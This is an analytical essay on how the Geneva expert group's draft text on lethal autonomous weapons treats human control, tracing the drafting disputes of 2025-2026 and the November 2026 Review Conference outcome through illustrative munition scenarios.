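The weights are only illustrative. In the nearest research, by Verdiesen and Dignum, panels from armed forces, foreign policy, NGOs and industry most consistently chose human oversight, predictability and accountability as the values that matter for autonomous weapons. That shows which values people care about but not how much of one they would give up for another, and the paper reports no published study that measured the weights. The choice of weights makes a large difference. If each part runs from 0 to 1, a system that gave its operator no time to intervene could still score 0.9. Someone who had read about Gaza would probably give time more weight, and no experiment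 could show that choice to be wrong.

The same difficulty arises with a single measure. Suppose trials of the munition cover 1,000 proposals, of which 900 are launchers and 100 are something else. With 20 seconds for each proposal, operators wrongly approve 40 of the 100 and lose 45 launchers by rejecting them. With two minutes, they wrongly approve only 10 but lose 225 launchers, mostly because the launchers drive away. The longer review prevents 30 mistaken strikes and lets 180 more launchers escape, so it is better only if one mistaken strike is worse than letting six launchers escape.

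Hepworth and colleagues find it paradoxical to field autonomous systems and then hold back their abilities to satisfy a requirement of human control. They could use a trial like this one to measure how much performance the requirement sacrifices, and campaigners could use it to measure how many mistakes a faster procedure causes. The trial can't settle how many escaped launchers are as bad as one wrecked school bus. The answer might reasonably change from place to place, since launchers that escape may go on to fire at a city. That is part of the American case against a fixed threshold, but a government still has to choose a figure for each weapon and each kind of place. In their Lieber Institute article, Mako and Al-Thani suggest that the United States adopt minimum review protocols and stricter control for high-risk functions, and either would require such a choice.

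Once the two-minute minimum is set, engineers can build a screen that rejects any earlier approval, measure how many planted false targets operators still approve, and report whether the munition passes.

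## What the Geneva draft text specifies and what it leaves open

Engineers can test a munition once someone has set the standard it must meet, and diplomats could set some of those standards in a treaty. By 2024 they had two texts to draw on. That year's list from the UN Secretary-General covers what people must be able to do, such as limit a weapon's targets and interrupt or deactivate it. The draft articles that the United States and several allies submitted in 2023 avoid the phrase "meaningful human control" and require good faith and due diligence from people who rely on a weapon's autonomous functions.

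In September 2026, Pakistan's delegation distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial automatic transcript. A commander who studies the test results diligently and then launches a munition that nobody can redirect or stop would probably satisfy the American draft articles but not the Secretary-General's list. Neither gives a numerical limit on how long or how widely a weapon may search.

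The Geneva expert group needed a text that supporters of both approaches could accept. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and kept revising it until the group adopted a final report on 4 September 2026.

### The draft of December 2025

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is an expert group's draft on lethal autonomous weapon systems. The version of 18 December 2025 was provisional and left open whether the result would be a treaty. Under its central sentence, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. This answers a question Swiss delegates raised in 2015 about what control is for. It does not settle how much control is enough, because "context-appropriate" leaves that to each case, much as "appropriate" does in American policy.

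According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair had just moved the sentence from the part about existing humanitarian law to the part about obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move favoured the side that thinks a control rule adds something to the law.

Under the draft text, States "should ensure" this control through five measures, among others. The table sorts the contents of each measure into checkable requirements, standards and open terms. A reviewer with access to the weapon and the army's records can determine from the facts whether a checkable requirement is met. Applying a standard takes judgement, and an open term provides almost no basis for that judgement.

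| Measure | Checkable requirement | Standard | Open term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible chain of command | A person assesses the legal obligations | How good the assessment must be | When the person makes it, and what "ethical considerations" demand |
| Limits on the weapon's effects | The army limits targets, duration, area and number of engagements | People can "adequately" anticipate and control the effects | How large the limits may be |
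| No changes to the mission by the system itself | The software blocks such changes unless a person intervenes | Which changes are "significant" | Which person may intervene |
| Deactivation or self-destruction | The mechanism works | What counts as "timely" | Whether anyone must be able to stop a strike |
| Defined perimeter, military objects only | The weapon stays inside the perimeter | What counts as a "military" object | How large the perimeter may be |

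The munition that circles over 20 square kilometres of farmland for two hours could pass all five. The army using it would name a responsible commander, record her legal assessment, lock the software and set the perimeter. The army would not need a way to call the munition back, because the draft joins the means of stopping a weapon with "and/or". A munition that destroys itself after two hours meets that wording, although nobody can stop it before then.

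The forty munitions sent after a retreating brigade, across 300 square kilometres and for 24 hours, might also be allowed under the draft, because they have a perimeter and a time limit and the commander's staff have anticipated the strikes in villages. The draft would require an army to set limits but would not restrict which limits it chose. A delegate of the Red Cross, which wants to keep these measures, said in September that they "don't prescribe specific thresholds" for either area or time.

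Still, the measures give reviewers more to work with than the phrase alone does. A reviewer could reject a munition with no time limit, or one with software that can widen its own search area. The draft calls for a new review when a modification significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, which is close to what the organisation Article 36 recommended in 2017. It also calls for realistic testing, training and understandable interfaces. These are ordinary specifications to a designer, and a ministry could start writing tests for them without waiting for a definition of "control".

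### Which weapons the text covers

None of this applies to a weapon that falls outside the group's description of an autonomous weapon. The December draft describes a system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said hours before the group adopted its report that the final version should be read as describing what a system can do, whatever its designers intended.

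This closes one loophole. If the circling munition can strike without its operator's approval, the text covers it even if the army always assigns an operator. But if the munition cannot fire until she approves the strike, it probably falls outside the description, so the measures on human control would not stop her from approving targets without reviewing them. The Red Cross's 2021 proposal has the same gap.

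The words "specific group of targets" apparently mark which weapons the description excludes. The chair also explained that they mean a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon is not excluded if it is given only a class of targets and decides which of them to strike. This distinction may be hard to apply to the forty munitions, because their commander sends them against one particular brigade, but each munition strikes any vehicle that matches a profile. A government that wanted to escape the text would argue that the brigade is a specific group, and its critics would reply that the munitions select vehicles by profile.

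### What the drafters took out

By the summer of 2026, the draft required "human judgement and control" and put the context in a separate paragraph. At the September session, the chair proposed "control and human judgement" instead, and that order remained. Delegations gave serious reasons for and against the change.

Israel had objected that the older wording, read as one concept, suggested that people must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Britain argued that armed forces also need controls other than those exercised by people. Pakistan answered that people take every control measure, and that "control" without "human" could be read to mean that a machine could control itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) also wanted "human" attached to both words. Belgium said that many delegations, including its own, had started from "meaningful human control" and had already compromised once.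 The wording now no longer included "meaningful", and "human" no longer came directly before "control".

Other deletions removed provisions a reviewer could have checked. The December draft limited the number of engagements a weapon could carry out by itself, but the text before delegates on 1 September did not. Denmark welcomed the change. Norway, Nigeria and the Red Cross wanted the words back, and Norway pointed out that capping engagements until someone renews the authorisation is a practical way to keep a weapon within its commander's intentions. Of the December draft's limits, this one bears most directly on the forty munitions, because it would make an army decide how many strikes one order may cover.

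By July, the draft no longer contained the restriction to military objects. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published in August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked states to restore it in a stricter form, as a restriction to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A tank does not change in this way, so a commander's judgement that it is a military object stays true for longer. The ICRC also regretted that the draft had no ban on weapons that target people, and proposed a clause covering any weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. A reviewer could check a weapon's target profile against both proposed rules long before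 a war.

Even so, the Red Cross called the July draft a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations and urged states to preserve it, particularly a paragraph requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons work. The December version did not use those four terms, which Russia had rejected in 2025. The terms matter to engineers because at least two of them, reliability and traceability, can be turned directly into tests, though explainability is harder to define.

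Some delegations complained that the terms had no agreed meaning in humanitarian law. On 3 September In den Bosch kept the paragraph but added an explanation of what the terms meant there, according to the United Nations transcript. He also softened a neighbouring duty on states, from ensuring that people understand a weapon to ensuring that they can understand it. When he presented the adopted report a week later, he mentioned the requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and effects but left out the four terms, perhaps only because the speech was short. If the four terms did disappear, an army could show that its operators had been able to understand a weapon without showing how often it fails.

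The same revision removed a paragraph under which states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully. The chair explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", because it implies a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that already exist. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. The paragraph was removed because delegations could not agree on the verb, which would determine how far it bound them. They do not seem to have been confused about what it forbade.

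### Control before launch or until impact

The hardest argument in September was over one sentence in the chair's text. It allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the attack would comply with humanitarian law.

Pakistan thought the word "provided" was dangerous because a government could make that determination in good faith before launch and claim to have met the whole requirement, even if it could do little to restrain the weapon afterwards. Sri Lanka called "indirect" control a loophole that would let armies reduce control to programming. Norway objected that a determination before activation is not always enough, since the duty of constant care in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires people to reassess as circumstances change. Israel, by contrast, feared that others would read the sentence as requiring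 a human determination for each use. Governments that had discussed the subject for years could therefore read the same sentence as too weak or too strong. This is ordinary ambiguity, which redrafting could remove.

Ireland proposed that people must remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this seemed to demand constant control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack, and suggested deleting the reference to the whole operation.

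Norway offered a narrower reading, under which people must be able to apply the result of a judgement to the weapon at the moment the law requires that judgement. A ship's crew would then not need to intervene against each incoming missile unless the law required a new judgement about each one. The munition over the farmland is different because the facts behind a judgement can change within two hours.

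How much the Norwegian reading requires therefore depends on existing law, which is disputed. The international lawyer Sari (2026) argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object the weapon selects. If so, nobody can fully meet that duty when activating the weapon, because the target is not yet known. Even a commander who had set tight limits beforehand would have to complete the verification later or leave it to the machine. Eric Jensen would accept leaving it to a capable machine, but the Red Cross would not. Better wording can make this choice clear, but governments that disagree about the law would still have to make it.

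As a compromise, the United States proposed a measure on redirecting, suspending or cancelling an engagement, or otherwise intervening, "to the extent feasible". A designer could take this as a reason to fit a data link wherever one would work. But an army that wanted to save cost or weight could argue that a link was not feasible, and critics would have little basis in the wording to dispute that.

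### Neither mandatory nor optional

Delegations also disagreed about whether all the listed measures should be mandatory. The Red Cross wanted every measure to apply to every autonomous weapon, though the details could vary. Australia could not support wording that required the measures in all circumstances, and Canada denied that they were cumulative obligations. Israel proposed that control "can include, where appropriate," the listed measures. Bangladesh complained that phrases like "can limit" risked turning safeguards into options.

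The chair responded with an introductory sentence that left unclear whether the measures were compulsory. Norway praised it as "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan preferred a mandatory list but accepted the sentence as second best. Ukraine said that leaving a term undefined can be a deliberate strategy, but that states should choose it knowing that others may exploit the gap.

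This vagueness helped the negotiators but may harm anyone who has to apply the text. A weapons reviewer in a cautious army would probably treat the listed measures as requirements, while a reviewer in another army could skip half of them, and both could cite the same sentence in support. Both may understand each measure perfectly, so the uncertainty doesn't come from the meaning of "control".

The American position was stricter in places than its reputation suggests. The delegation thought the existing rules on attacks always required three measures: using the weapon within a responsible chain of human command, assessing its anticipated effects, and limiting harm to civilians. It also objected that the chair's "can" was too weak, because the law requires people to limit a weapon's effects, not just to be able to. Its examples of such limits included restrictions on scale, duration and area,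 and adjustments to the types of target.

However, they would not accept a duty to deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner", since humanitarian law sets no general time limits on weapons. They instead proposed deactivating a weapon, where feasible, once it no longer serves its military purpose, an idea borrowed from the 1996 protocol on mines. This would allow the munition to keep searching for as long as its commander had a use for it.

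### Adoption and two more years

Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the text's references to control and human judgement do not establish legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law or require constant direct control. It also said that "must" in the text binds each state only to the extent of that state's existing obligations, which matters because Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I. Türkiye also opposed treating the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

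Israel and Australia had taken a view of control similar to Türkiye's during the week. Belgium, by contrast, wanted to avoid a text that merely restated the law. A post published by the Lieber Institute concluded that the final report does little more than that. This is a fair judgement of the report's legal duties but less fair to the measures themselves, since no existing treaty on the conduct of attacks requires an army to define a search perimeter.

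The group recommended that the parties endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how to continue, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week. Austria told the meeting that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed, but it still wanted the text to become the basis for negotiating a protocol. Russia welcomed the report, repeated that each state should choose the forms and methods of control, and saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions.

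The parties met for their Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Midway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign ran the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports.

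Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and on the last night negotiators argued over a handful of words until after four in the morning. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding. A diplomat from a country that favours new law called the outcome disappointing but said it "could have been much worse".

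### Words or commitment

When governments had to name particular measures, they came close together on several. Russia's 2024 list and the American proposals of September 2026 overlap a good deal, though China differs from both. If the vagueness of "control" were the main obstacle, governments should have drawn apart.

| Measure | Russia, 2024 | United States, September 2026 | China, September 2026 |
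|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on types of target | Yes | Yes, as one way to direct the effects | Yes |
| Limits on duration, area and scale | Yes | Yes, as ways to limit civilian harm | No, because the wording is "quite limiting" |
| Means of intervening or deactivating | Yes, in time | Where feasible | Designed in "as needed" |

Russia accepts limits on targets, duration and area as means of control but refuses to let a treaty impose them, so its government evidently understands what such limits are. The United States evidently does too, since it was willing to write them into the text as ways of meeting duties it already accepts. Clearer wording would not change either position and might harden it, because a state that wants to keep its freedom has more to lose from a clause that everyone reads the same way.

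Many of the September disputes over wording were also about legal effect. The paragraph on manufacture and transfer failed because of the word "shall". The introduction to the list of measures was deliberately vague so that states could disagree about whether it bound them. Türkiye accepted "control" after stating for the record that the word created no new standard.

But some of the disagreement would remain even if every government agreed to be bound. States differ over whether people must be able to stop a weapon after launch, whether it may target people, and how many strikes one order may cover. China objects to having limits on duration and area at all. These are disputes about what armies may do, and the negotiators have described them clearly enough to vote on, if the Convention allowed votes. Confusion about meaning accounts for the smallest share of the disagreement. The clearest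 example was the sentence on direct and indirect control, which several delegations offered to rewrite within a day.

Governments can also agree on limits more easily because the measures contain no numbers. Russia and the United States can both endorse a limit on duration even if one has thirty minutes in mind and the other a day. If the draft had named a figure, some governments that now appear to agree about limits would have disagreed.
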